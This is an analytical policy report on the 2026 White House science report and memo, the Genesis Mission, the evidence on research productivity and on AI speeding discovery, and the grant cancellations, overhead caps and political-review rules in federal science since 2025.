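X-Labs are for projects too large for one professor's laboratory and too far from a product for a company. Kratsios has in mind teams of ten to a hundred people who work for about five years and cost tens of millions of dollars. At $200,000 per person, a team of 50 would cost $10 million a year, as much as 40 standard NIH grants of about $250,000 a year. An X-Lab employs its own scientists and engineers full time, and NSF pays it for reaching milestones. It could, for example, map the brain circuits behind motivation in several small mammals and publish the data.

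Finally, metascience units would run experiments on grantmaking. An NIH unit might choose half of the agency's review panels at random, give them golden tickets, and later compare the research that each half funded. It could also follow applicants who narrowly missed getting a grant, to see whether the panels had rejected good ideas. Agencies could use the results to decide which of the other devices to keep. But the experiments would take years, since a five-year grant made in 2027 wouldn't end until 2032, well after Trump's term.

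### How does the report compare with The Endless Frontier?

Kratsios presents his report as a successor to Bush's and often quotes Bush in support. Kratsios and Bush agree most clearly on why the government should pay for basic research.

| | The Endless Frontier (1945) | New Golden Age report (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Should the government fund basic research? | Yes, because industry won't fund enough of it | Yes, although industry now funds more than a third of it |
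| Who should do the research? | Mainly universities and research institutes | Universities, companies and new independent organizations |
| Who should set priorities? | Largely scientists | Elected officials |
| How long should funding last? | Five years or longer | A mix, with more grants of five years or longer |
| Who should run the program? | One new agency | Existing agencies, with new units inside them |
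| What would it cost? | $122.5 million a year by the fifth year | No estimate |

The biggest disagreement is over who chooses the research. Bush wanted universities to control its scope as well as its methods. Kratsios argues that only the parts of the system that answer to voters can set priorities, and that the independent role of federally funded scientists is to design and carry out the research. This division of roles is closer to OSRD's wartime weapons contracts than to the agency Bush proposed for peacetime.

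It also fits awkwardly with Kratsios's first goal, that in ten years researchers should feel free to pursue "vital questions" they can't pursue now. Scientists with a Pioneer Award largely choose their own questions, while the government sets at least the general problem for those who work on a national mission. The two kinds of research compete for the same budget.

Kratsios says agencies should fund both, directing research where direction would speed it up and letting scientists explore where "the fog is too thick" to plan. That's a reasonable principle, and he cites cases where abstract mathematics became useful much later. But he doesn't say how much money each should get. Officials would decide that, so the report could give scientists more freedom or less.

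His account of the Genesis Mission has the same problem. He writes that its design reflects a belief that the government should "shape the arena rather than direct discovery", but the government chose the mission's 33 challenges, even if some are very broad. In the memo, he and Vought also warn agencies against projects that use AI without a clear reason. That warning could prevent some of the waste the DOE competition risked.

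Donovan points out that Bush printed his advisory committees' reports as appendices, so readers can trace his recommendations to their sources. Kratsios writes that he consulted researchers, entrepreneurs and investors, but he doesn't include their advice. Donovan also finds Kratsios's recommendations vague next to Bush's, which covered details such as patent rights and committee members' pay. This criticism is largely fair to the report, but the memo is more specific in places, with targets for the length of grants, the speed of decisions and the private share of prizes.

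### What does the memo require?

The FY2028 memo is one of the research priorities memos that the White House issues every year. Kratsios and Vought wrote most of it in terms of what agencies "should" do or "consider", often "as appropriate". The memo's firmest requirements are in its one-page section on implementation.

Agencies are to take account of the research priorities, including the Genesis Mission, in the 2028 budget requests they send to OMB. That gives agencies a good reason to follow the guidance. But fiscal year 2028 doesn't begin until October 2027, and Congress can still fund other priorities.

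The 90-day action plans deal with how agencies work, covering funding methods, scientific talent, experiments on grantmaking, and cooperation with industry and other partners. The head of each agency with at least $3 billion in research budget authority, which is legal permission to commit money, must list specific actions, dates and responsible offices. In *OSTP Releases "Science: A New Golden Age"*, an article for the biology federation FASEB, Cobb (2026) says the plans cover all nine of the memo's priorities. The memo is narrower, because it excludes budget requests from the plans and asks how agencies will use their 2026 and 2027 money. An agency could therefore file a complete plan that barely mentions the Genesis Mission.

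Some proposals are also weaker in the memo than in the report. In the report, Kratsios wants every federal science agency to have a metascience unit with direct access to the agency's head and the power to make program offices take part in experiments. He warns that units without this power would only write reports. In the memo, he and Vought ask agencies to assess whether to set up such units "where appropriate" and don't mention giving them that power.

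Agencies can do a fair amount without a new law. NIH and NSF already have other transaction authority, which they can use to fund unusual organizations such as X-Labs. In 2010, Congress gave agencies broad authority to run prizes. Agencies can also change the length of many grants and try new ways of reviewing proposals.

Other changes would need Congress, which alone can provide more money for the Genesis Mission and would probably have to create any new agency modeled on DARPA. Federal law also requires NIH to peer-review grant applications, so NIH could add golden tickets to its review panels more easily than replace the panels. A later administration could also undo whatever agencies adopt on their own. Kratsios seems aware of this. In his testimony the day after the report came out, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), he called the report and memo "policy guidance" and said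 he hoped to "codify" the recommendations in Congress.

### What had agencies done by late October?

The action plans were due on October 19, 2026. No agency appears to have published one by the end of the month, and the news list on the White House's *Office of Science and Technology Policy* page has no notice about them between October 9 and October 29. Agencies may still have met the deadline, since the plans go to Kratsios and Vought and the memo doesn't require anyone to publish them, but outsiders can't yet check what the agencies promised.

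NSF has given the best public indication of its plans. In a September 10 letter to researchers, *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026) wrote that scientists could request grants of five years or longer under more than $1.5 billion of funding opportunities that NSF had released in August. That is about 17% of NSF's 2026 budget. This option doesn't guarantee that NSF will award more long grants, but it's a concrete change to a large part of its basic research.

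Stone also promised more short grants, golden tickets, and a series of "Grand Research Challenges". NSF will try distributed review, in which applicants typically judge one another's proposals. He wrote that NSF will never tell scientists which method to use when it sets a goal, and that it will keep separate programs for questions that scientists choose. Because he still called NSF's existing review process the "gold standard", NSF seems to be adding to the old system rather than replacing it. Some of the additions also predate the White House report. NSF announced X-Labs in May, two months before Kratsios published the report.

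The administration has announced other programs. AIP's *The Week of Oct 12, 2026* put the package from the October 8 summit at $6 billion, and NASA launched two initiatives for the event (NASA, 2026). These announcements show that the White House is still promoting the report, but they are weaker evidence that agencies have changed how they choose research, which is the subject of the action plans.

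### How did people respond?

Some of the report's ideas have support outside the administration. According to Eos, the recommendations largely match those that Marcia McNutt, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, made in June. McNutt also wanted scientists to use AI to work more efficiently and to learn more about what industry needs.

A supporter writing in City Journal argues that agencies still fund universities mainly through the postwar grant, although research has become much larger and more bureaucratic. The author says giving existing institutions more money without reform would just produce more of the same, but acknowledges that science will need more money from Congress, philanthropy and industry. The author runs science policy at the Foundation for American Innovation and discloses that Kratsios used to serve on its board. That connection is a reason for some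 caution, though the argument doesn't depend on it.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organization, gave the report more qualified support. In *What Does it Take to Deliver a New Golden Age?*, FAS calls it a "serious reimagining" of the scientific enterprise but thinks its success depends on what agencies can carry out. FAS has long wanted metascience units, for example, but worries they will lack authority, money and trained staff. It suggests trying new grantmaking methods at one designated agency first, so that a failed experiment doesn't disrupt the agencies' main work.

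Donovan is much more critical. He complains that Kratsios presents DARPA-style agencies as a new idea, although the first dates from 1958. This seems unfair, since Kratsios discusses DARPA's history and says that some of his mechanisms already exist and need wider use. Donovan's objection works better against the White House's claim to have rethought the whole system. He also thinks X-Labs differ from national laboratories mainly in being newer. Kratsios could point to a real, though fairly modest, difference in that an X-Lab is meant to close when its project ends, while a national laboratory is permanent.

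Several scientists told reporters that the report would favor business over basic research. Eos quotes Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of the NIH institutes, who sees an attempt to turn science funding into "a venture capital model". Kratsios admires how investors manage risk but warns that they can push scientists toward quick revenue. Keivan Stassun, an astrophysicist and former member of NSF's governing board, thinks the plan underinvests in fundamental research. The memo, however, asks agencies to raise the share of foundational research. But if Congress cut an agency's budget in half, the agency would have to double that share just to keep spending the same amount on foundational research.

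Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists is more concerned about independence. She told Eos that the report has no clear system of accountability, and that giving money to individuals could move research away from universities, which have established ways of investigating misconduct. Her worry about individual grants applies more to independent organizations than to awards like the Pioneer, which universities still administer. Kratsios wants studies to be reproducible and free of conflicts of interest, and he writes that a properly accountable system protects scientists' freedom, but he doesn't explain what would protect a scientist whose results embarrassed the government.

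Many objections are about the administration's other actions. At the July 22 hearing, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said that new initiatives "mean nothing" when agencies cancel grants midway and delay others for months. NPR's *Trump officials herald a golden age of science* (2026) also reported Democrats' view that the plan hides damage to American science. Neal Lane, a former NSF director, expects the administration to use the report to justify further cuts.

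Commentators interested in reform also describe this conflict. *Tentative agreement on how science should be supported?* (Clancy, 2026) quotes the editor Ari Schulman, who sees two stories in the administration's science policy: one in which the government frees scientists from paperwork and supports them early in their careers, and another in which it cracks down, including on elite universities.

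OMB's proposed grant rule shows how these aims could conflict. A reviewer might use a golden ticket to save an unusual proposal, and a political appointee could then reject it. FAS adds that scientists would need prior approval to pay publication costs from their grants, which would make it harder for them to share results openly, as the administration asks them to do in its own research standards. Vought, whose office wrote the rule, also signed the memo asking agencies to cut paperwork and give scientists more autonomy.

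## Does the evidence support the case for changing the system?

The New Golden Age report's case for change depends on three claims: research has become less productive, agencies should fund people rather than projects, and AI will greatly speed up discovery. Progress in many fields costs more than it used to, but the federal funding system is probably not the main reason. The best study of funding people supports it, though only for a small elite. AI has already transformed mathematics, but there is much less evidence of this in fields that depend on experiments. DOE also doesn't appear to have published a way to tell whether it has doubled research productivity.

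### Has research become less productive?

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), in which the economists Bloom, Jones and two colleagues measured research productivity by dividing a field's rate of progress by the number of researchers working in it.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses the computer chip as its main example. From 1971 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or grew about 35% a year. The paper estimates the research behind this by adding up the relevant spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then dividing by the average earnings of college-educated men to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold by 2014, while chips kept improving at the same rate.

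The number of transistors on a chip grew about 35% a year in both 1971 and 2014, but the 2014 growth took 18 times as much research effort. If researchers had stayed as productive as in 1971, growth would have reached 630% a year. Estimates of the fall in research productivity across the whole industry range from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on which spending counts as chip research.

Other fields show the same pattern. The drug figures are from a 2012 study that Kratsios cites, and the others are from Bloom and colleagues.

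| Field | Measure of progress | Fall in progress per unit of research |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Growth in transistors per chip | 18-fold, 1971–2014 |
| Crops | Growth in yields | About 5% a year |
| Drugs | New drugs per billion dollars | About 80-fold since 1950 |
| U.S. economy | Growth in productivity | 41-fold since the 1930s |

In the economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold, while productivity growth fell by somewhat less than half. The 41-fold fall in research productivity therefore comes mostly from the extra effort. The economists also measure progress in percentages, and a 35% improvement added far more transistors to a chip in 2014 than in 1971. They concede that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. When Kratsios writes that growth in crop yields has stayed "mostly flat", he means that yields kept rising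 at about the same rate.

The evidence is weaker for his claim that drug approvals have flatlined since the 1990s. The Food and Drug Administration's main drug center approved about 30 new drugs a year in that decade and more than 45 a year from 2015 to 2024. Jack Scannell, the lead author of the 2012 study, also co-wrote a 2020 article that found the long decline had stopped around 2010. Still, approvals grew more slowly than NIH's budget, which more than doubled.

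### Are papers less disruptive?

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) tried to measure originality directly, using citations, in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*. If later authors cite a paper but not the older work it drew on, the paper has presumably replaced that work. If they cite both, the paper has probably just added to the older work.

Suppose ten later papers cite a paper, its sources, or both. Five cite only the paper, two cite both, and three cite only the sources. The paper's score is (5 − 2) / 10, or 0.3, on a scale from −1 to 1. Across 45 million papers published from 1945 to 2010, the average score fell by more than 90% in every broad field.

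Holst and colleagues (2024) argued that gaps in the data caused most of the measured decline in disruptiveness. A paper with no recorded references gets the maximum disruption score of 1, because no later paper can be counted as citing both it and its sources. Such records are more common for older papers. When Holst and colleagues removed them, most of the decline disappeared. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that the decline remains after they adjust for the missing references.

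Even if they are right, their original study found that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant, while average scores fell as the total number of papers grew. That fits Kratsios's complaint that breakthroughs arrive no faster despite the extra research, but it isn't evidence that breakthroughs have become rarer.

### Is the funding system to blame?

Kratsios blames the decline largely on paperwork, cautious review panels and an academic system that favors established scientists. But the chip figures come from companies, which pay for most of their own research and don't need an NSF panel's approval. Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in more than 85% of a large set of publicly traded firms, by about 10% a year on average. A later study, cited by the science-of-science blog Nintil, used the same method and found declines in Germany and China.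 Since the problem appears in companies and in countries with very different funding systems, American grant rules can't be the whole explanation.

The usual alternative explanation for the slowdown is that researchers have already made the easier discoveries. CSIS notes that Galileo could study gravity with household objects, while physicists now use billion-dollar detectors. It considers the cause unclear and mentions other theories, such as divisions between disciplines. Bloom and colleagues suggest that chip research may have become less productive because it expanded so fast.

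Kratsios accepts that some slowdown may be natural but notes that people have wrongly declared fields finished before. One of Max Planck's professors told him that physics was nearly complete, not long before Planck helped start quantum mechanics. New tools and institutions could likewise reopen a field that seems finished, but we can't tell from this example which reforms would do so.

Some of the evidence does suggest that institutions are part of the problem. In a study that Kratsios cites, Azoulay and others found that after a star biomedical scientist died unexpectedly, outsiders published more in the star's field, and their papers were more likely than others to become highly cited. This is good evidence that leading scientists can hold back newcomers, since the timing of an unexpected death is unrelated to how many good ideas are left in a field.

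In a 2018 survey, scientists reported spending nearly half of their federally funded research time on paperwork and other administrative tasks. Cutting that share from half to a quarter would increase the time left for research by 50%. That large gain would make the cut worthwhile, even though a 5% annual decline in research productivity would cancel it out in about eight years.

### Is public research still worth paying for?

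Research can become less productive by Bloom's measure and still be a very good investment. A 1% improvement is worth more in a large economy than in a small one, so it can justify many more researchers. Kratsios himself writes that federally funded science still earns a high return, citing a study by Fieldhouse and Mertens.

In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens searched the postwar budgets of five federal agencies for large changes that weren't responses to the state of the economy, then traced what happened to business productivity. Successive versions of the paper put the return on nondefense research at 140% to 300%, which means that an extra dollar of accumulated research raised business output by roughly $1.40 to $3 a year. The gains took most of a decade to appear.

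These estimates are uncertain because many other things affect productivity over ten years. But even a much lower return would justify spending more on nondefense research. The estimates cover research under the existing system, so they make large cuts hard to defend, although a reformed system might produce higher returns.

Fieldhouse and Mertens didn't find a similar productivity gain from defense research, and the Defense Department accounts for about four-fifths of the Genesis Mission contributions that officials have itemized. Those contributions may therefore not produce the returns found for civilian research. Defense research is meant to improve security rather than business productivity, so this result doesn't show that it is wasteful.

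*America, Jump-Started* (2023), Gross and Sampat's study of OSRD contracts, is more encouraging for the mission. It compared places and technologies that received a lot of wartime research money with those that received less. Patenting grew faster in the first group after the war, and the difference lasted until at least the 1970s. High-tech employment also grew. Most of the funding was for applied research on problems the government had chosen, so directed research can have lasting benefits. However, OSRD spent heavily in places that already had strong universities and companies, during a war that gave everyone the same urgent goal. Nine-month awards spread across 33 challenges may not have the same effect.

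### Does it work better to fund people?

The main evidence comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private philanthropy that supports biomedical scientists under the slogan "people, not projects". For many years it offered renewable five-year funding, according to Government Executive (2014). HHMI tolerated early failures and let scientists change direction, while NIH grants were usually shorter and tied to a detailed plan.

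In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared how output changed for 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s and for 393 who had won prestigious early-career awards but relied mainly on NIH. They weighted the second group so that its record before the appointments resembled the first group's.

HHMI's support was associated with a 39% increase in papers and a 96% increase in papers in the top 1% by citations. HHMI scientists also published more papers that did poorly by their own earlier standards and moved into new topics more often. Both would be expected if they were taking more risks.

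People sometimes exaggerate the result. Nintil quotes an article that describes HHMI's scientists as "96 percent more likely to produce breakthrough work", but the study counted highly cited papers, and not all of those are breakthroughs.

The comparison is careful, but HHMI didn't choose scientists at random. Its reviewers may have seen promise that a publication record doesn't show, and those scientists might have done better anyway. HHMI's prestige might also attract citations. Azoulay and two other colleagues tested that separately and found that an appointment only slightly and briefly increased citations to a scientist's earlier papers, so prestige probably explains little of the 96%.

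A bigger problem for policy is that HHMI offers money, time, freedom and status together, so the study can't show which of these matters most, or whether adding two years to an ordinary grant would get similar results. Both groups were also far above average, and Nintil notes that HHMI focuses on a narrow elite. The benefits might be much smaller for a typical NIH grantee, who may gain more from reviewers' advice on a plan.

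This study is also in some tension with the one on the deaths of star scientists. If leading scientists keep newcomers out, giving more of these scientists long, generous grants could make the problem worse. Agencies could reduce this risk by reserving many of the grants for people early in their careers, as Kratsios recommends.

### What about NIH's own version?

NIH started the Pioneer Award in 2004 as an experiment. Researchers had complained that ordinary grants discouraged risk by requiring detailed plans and preliminary data. Many also thought that past innovation was a good guide to future innovation.

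In a 2012 outcome evaluation of the program, Lal, Wilson and colleagues studied the awards from the first three years. They used citation data and expert reviewers to judge how influential and innovative the research was, and compared the Pioneers with other groups of researchers, including holders of matched ordinary grants.

Kratsios writes that the Pioneer Award's results are comparable to HHMI's. His source is a 2014 article whose lead author, Francis Collins, was running NIH at the time. Collins knew the program well but also had a stake in it. NIH made only about 35 awards in the period that Lal and colleagues studied, so a few exceptional scientists could have changed the averages a lot. NIH also picked the recipients because they seemed exceptional, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the award from their talent.

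A better approach is to compare winners with people who nearly won. IDA, the research organization that ran the Pioneer evaluation, did this for a related NIH award for early-career scientists, comparing 115 winners with 120 applicants who scored well but received no award. The groups may still differ, but much less than Pioneers differ from ordinary grantees.

Some of Kratsios's other examples are weaker. He notes that more than 40 former NSF graduate fellows have won Nobel Prizes. NSF has chosen some of the country's best science students since 1952, so many of them would probably have done well without the fellowship. His evidence that fast grants don't sacrifice quality comes largely from people who ran or supported such a program.

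The evidence on ordinary peer review is also mixed. Kratsios cites research showing that reviewers often disagree about the same NIH proposal. But Li and Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that those with better review scores produced more publications, citations and patents, even after they controlled for the scientists' past records. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed the data and found that scores distinguished poorly among the best proposals. Most of the hard decisions are among those proposals, since NIH funds only the best-scoring ones. Panels seem able to reject weak proposals but not to rank strong ones, which is a good reason to test golden tickets or lotteries among the strong ones.

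None of these studies tests the Genesis approach, in which the government pays scientists to work on problems it chooses. Myers (2020) found in *The Elasticity of Science* that NIH has to offer a lot of money to get a scientist to change topics even slightly. He also found that targeted grants may be worth the extra cost because they attract more productive scientists. This suggests that directing research can work but is likely to be expensive.

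### Will AI speed up discovery?

AI has already produced results in mathematics. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about transformations of infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal version of its model Claude found a counterexample, and a formal version of the proof passed computer checks, according to the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. In October, the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of AI agents had taken 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long.

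These results are strong evidence that AI can help with more than routine work. But private companies produced them without the Genesis platform, and the government can't claim credit for AI progress that would have happened anyway. It could still help by giving more scientists access to such models and by supplying data that companies don't have.

Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI, because a computer can check a proof and no physical experiments are needed. Suppose a biology project takes ten months, with four spent on reading, planning and analysis and six on experiments. If AI made the first part ten times faster, the project would still take 6.4 months, and the laboratory could complete only about 56% more projects. Even if the first part took no time, output would rise by only 67%. To double its output, the laboratory would also have to run its experiments faster or need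 fewer of them.

Codreanu and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *AI in Science*, a survey of 637 American and British scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. Yet about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was moving to later stages of research, such as testing.

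Saving seven hours a week is a lot, but it gives someone who works 50 hours about 16% more time for other work, which is far from doubling. The survey relies on scientists' own estimates, and two of the organizations behind it develop AI. The time saved could understate the benefit if AI also helps scientists find better questions.

Automated laboratories could help clear the backlog, especially in fields where experiments are similar and quick, as they often are in materials science. CSIS describes a robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days, more than a typical doctoral student would run in four years. Kratsios acknowledges that cells take time to divide and that particle physicists lack the data to choose among their theories, even with better AI.

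### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, 2026) analyzed about 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI research covered a range of topics about 5% narrower, and follow-up papers engaged with one another about 22% less.

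Some of the individual advantage is probably due to who adopts AI, since ambitious scientists at rich institutions may adopt it first. Much of the data also predates today's AI agents. A 5% narrowing is fairly small, but it could plausibly grow, because AI works best where there is already a lot of data, so scientists who use it tend to work on the same topics.

The Genesis Mission could add to this. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil considers a problem well suited to AI if a model keeps improving as it grows and trains on more data. He wants to give teams working on such problems much more computing power and data. That's a sensible way to get results, but it favors fields that already have good data. IFP warns that fields without suitable data or instruments will still need support.

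The mission might also broaden research in some places. Alex Jentsch, a physicist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, told Zhang that the mission had helped researchers there explore less obvious uses of AI. He said that trying something new can be risky for a career, which is one reason scientists get stuck in their habits.

### How would anyone know that productivity had doubled?

Officials have described the goal in several ways. Gil told Axios, in *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026), that the goal was to double the productivity and impact of spending on science research and development. At other times he has applied it to all American research and development, most of which companies pay for. A statement from Brookhaven National Laboratory gives the national laboratories five years to double theirs, which would take growth of about 15% a year. Measuring progress on each version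 would take different data, and "impact" could mean anything from citations to cheaper electricity.

The executive order doesn't settle the matter. Converge Digest, a technology news site, noted that the order sets no quantitative scientific outcomes. According to MeriTalk, the annual reports to the president must cover topics including the platform's status, its users, and key research outcomes. DOE could include a productivity measure in those reports, but the order doesn't require one.

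On the mission's first anniversary, the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) repeated the goal and listed the mission's projects, participating institutions, support from partners and a new supercomputer. These are mostly resources and activities, and all of them could double without any increase in discoveries. The same is true of most of the measures that Granted AI, a software vendor, attributes to Gil: computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, what AI models can solve, and how many scientists use them.

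Counting papers would be a worse measure. By that measure, the AI users in Hao's study would already have exceeded the goal. Kratsios himself warns that AI will make it trivial to produce more papers, and that gains for individual scientists may not add up to progress for science.

Bloom's measure is closer to what people care about, but it makes the goal look very demanding. Doubling research productivity in ten years requires growth of about 7% a year. Across the whole economy, it has fallen by about 5% a year, so the mission would have to raise that rate by 12 percentage points. Research would end up more than three times as productive as under the old trend. If the number of researchers stayed the same, the economy's productivity growth would have to double, say from 1% a year to 2%. That increase would show up in the statistics, but perhaps not by 2035, given how long the gains took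 to appear in Fieldhouse and Mertens's study.

DOE could more easily measure progress on particular challenges. IFP urged it to set clear outcomes for a few priorities, such as how much the mission should reduce the cost of electricity or nuclear cleanup. Some projects have numerical targets, but the targets vary in usefulness. Halving the time to develop a reactor would matter a great deal to a power company. GridFM 2.0, a project led by Brookhaven, aims to simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in a day, but the simulations will matter only if they lead grid operators to make better decisions.

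It would still be hard to know how much of any improvement was due to the mission, because scientists everywhere are adopting AI. DOE could find out by following the teams that narrowly missed an award and comparing them with the winners. It turned down the great majority of applications, so it should have plenty of near misses.

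## What else has changed in federal science since 2025?

Since January 2025, the Trump administration has canceled thousands of research grants, tried to cap overhead payments, given political appointees more say over awards, and asked Congress for very large budget cuts. Some of these actions involve more money than the Genesis Mission. Courts and Congress have blocked or reversed many of the largest changes, but the loss of staff and advisers has been harder to undo.

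### Canceled grants

In the postwar system, an agency that awarded a multi-year grant normally paid it to the end unless the researcher broke the rules or money ran short. In early 2025, NIH and NSF began ending grants because the administration objected to their subjects, such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or transgender health. NIH also froze grants to particular universities, including Harvard.

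NIH terminated 2,291 active grants between February and August 2025, according to Oliveira's *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers’ demographic groups* (2026). It took back $2.45 billion of the $5.08 billion it had awarded through those grants. The researchers had already spent the rest, and Oliveira thinks much of that was probably wasted because the projects ended early.

Grant Witness, a group that tracks the cancellations, also counts frozen grants and later ones. Scott and Ross (2026) found in the group's June 2026 report, *NIH data updates*, that the affected NIH grants had $7.53 billion unspent when NIH first stopped them. Grants with $530 million of that were still terminated or frozen, so NIH had restored about 93% by value. Grant Witness' *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* (2026) put the lost funding at NSF at $693 million, not counting reinstated grants.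 Laboratories whose grants were restored may still have lost months of work and some of their staff.

White House spokesman Kush Desai told NPR Illinois (2026) that the administration was cutting "left-wing pet projects that are masquerading as 'scientific research'" and restoring trust in scientific bodies after the pandemic. An elected government can reasonably change which subjects it funds in the future. The lawsuits are mostly about whether it can cancel grants that researchers have already won, and whether it can choose which ones to cancel based on viewpoint.

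In June 2025, William Young, a federal judge in Boston, called NIH's termination of hundreds of grants "void and illegal" and ordered the agency to restore some of them (Waldman, 2025, *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*). Two months later, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let the cuts proceed while the case continued. The majority suggested that the challengers should have gone to a different court, according to *US Supreme Court lets Trump cut diversity-related NIH grants*, a Reuters report in The Annapurna Express. That court, the Court of Federal Claims, mainly awards money for broken contracts and can't usually order an agency to resume a grant. NIH later agreed to review proposals it had denied, withdrawn or frozen, Eos reports.

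Researchers at the University of California did better by relying on the First Amendment. According to Farella's *Thakur v. Trump* (2025), a timeline from the researchers' law firm, NIH, NSF and three other agencies admitted in the case in July 2026 that they had singled out grants that "expressed, or were presumed to express, viewpoints disfavored by the Administration." DOE instead admitted that in October 2025 it had ended 283 grants in states that voted for Kamala Harris and kept 340 in states that voted for Trump, solely because of the states' politics.

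In May 2026, an appeals court found that the DEI-based grant terminations probably violated the First Amendment, but it stopped protecting some grants that agencies had canceled by form letter (Bloomberg Government's *Anti-DEI UC Research Grant Cuts Are Likely Unconstitutional* (2026)). On November 16, the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal (CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* (2026)). The researchers' protection stays in place, but it covers only the University of California, and the Court's decision doesn't settle the question nationally.

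Other cases are still open. Harvard is defending its court victory over more than $2 billion in frozen grants on appeal. Law360's *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs In Claims Court* reported that the appeals judges seemed inclined to agree with Harvard. In September 2026, 17 researchers filed a new class action against NIH (Protect Democracy, *Complaint*, 2026).

NSF now also stops grants by suspending them. In April 2026 it suspended 18 at Berkeley, claiming that researchers hadn't fully disclosed foreign funding. The researchers told reporters they had received none. NSF had terminated two of the 18 grants in 2025, and a court had restored them. Ross (2026) points out in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* that suspensions don't appear in public grant records, so there may be more elsewhere.

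### The attempt to cap overhead

NIH announced in February 2025 that it would pay universities a flat 15% for indirect costs, instead of a rate negotiated with each one. DOE, NSF and the Defense Department announced similar caps over the next few months.

For a $1 million grant, the effect depends on whether the $1 million is only the researcher's direct costs or the whole award.

| | 50% rate | 15% rate | Change |
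|---|---|---|---|
| **$1 million in direct costs** | | | |
| Indirect costs | $500,000 | $150,000 | −$350,000 |
| Total award | $1,500,000 | $1,150,000 | −$350,000 |
| **$1 million in total** | | | |
| Direct costs | $667,000 | $870,000 | +$203,000 |
| Indirect costs | $333,000 | $130,000 | −$203,000 |

In the first case, the government saves $350,000, which the university has to find elsewhere. In the second, the government saves nothing, but the researcher gets 30% more for salaries, equipment and supplies. NIH estimated that its cap would save more than $4 billion a year, and administration officials also said that more money should go to research itself.

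They pointed out that private foundations often pay 15% or less. Universities replied that foundations let them charge some overhead as direct costs, and that a laboratory needs electricity, safety staff and a building whatever rate the government pays. A university that lost 70% of its overhead payments would probably have to do less research or subsidize it from tuition. The typical loss would be smaller, since NIH's effective rate averages about 42%.

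Federal judges in Massachusetts blocked all four caps, and an appeals court upheld the NIH ruling in January 2026. In August a judge ordered the government to pay the legal fees of the university association that had defeated the Defense Department's cap (Thomas and Scarcella, *US must pay university group's legal fees in case over Pentagon research*, 2026). Congress has also used its spending laws to ban changes to indirect cost rates. FAS's *Gil on the Hill* reports that the stopgap law that ended the 2025 government shutdown kept the ban.

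The administration hasn't given up on capping overhead. While NSF paused its cap, it added a term to new awards that would apply the 15% rate to the whole award if a court allowed it, according to Kean University's *Important Funding Agency Updates*. In the New Golden Age report, Kratsios also calls for the government to "rein in" overhead. University associations have proposed a compromise, the FAIR model, which would tie overhead payments more closely to each project's costs.

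### Who gets the final say?

Officials at NIH and NSF have always been free to overrule peer reviewers, but most of them were career scientists who usually followed the reviewers' advice. In an executive order on August 7, 2025, Trump told agencies to have senior political appointees review new funding opportunities and grants, and told those appointees not to defer routinely to peer reviewers. He also told agencies to favor applicants with lower overhead and to make grants easier to cancel.

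NIH carried out part of this in November 2025. According to Ginexi's *The Executive Orders Blocking Your NIH Grant*, every new NIH award from October 1 of that year has a clause letting the agency end it, "to the extent authorized by law," if it no longer serves agency priorities. The clause could matter more over time than the canceled grants. In July 2026 a judge ruled that the administration can't use a change in policy to rewrite the terms of existing grants (Law360's *Judge Says OMB Can't Change Grant Terms After Award*). That ruling helps people with older grants but may not help those who accepted the new clause.

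In May 2026, OMB proposed a rule that would go further and apply across the government. Political appointees would have the final say on research grants, and agencies could end active grants when their priorities changed (Vergano, 2026, *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say*). The rule would also restrict how researchers publish their results and work with people in other countries. Particle physicists are especially worried about the restriction on international work because their largest experiments are international. One physicist quoted in *How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* (Song, 2026) said it "could jeopardize the whole future of high-energy physics."

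Supporters of the rule have a real argument about accountability, similar to the one Truman made when he vetoed the first science foundation bill. But Truman wanted the power to choose the agency's director, which is quite different from having appointees judge individual proposals. In *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, the American Institute of Biological Sciences raises a different accountability problem, arguing that the rule would move control of spending from Congress, which created the grant programs, to the executive branch.

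The proposal drew almost half a million comments, and opponents threatened to sue (Roll Call, *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules*, 2026). It also met bipartisan resistance in Congress. In early August, senators included a delay of the rule in a short-term spending bill (Kovac, *U.S. lawmakers push to put controversial OMB research grant rules on hold*, 2026). The House passed the bill on September 1, and Trump signed it the next day. Section 157 bars OMB from issuing this rule or a similar one through December 11, 2026.

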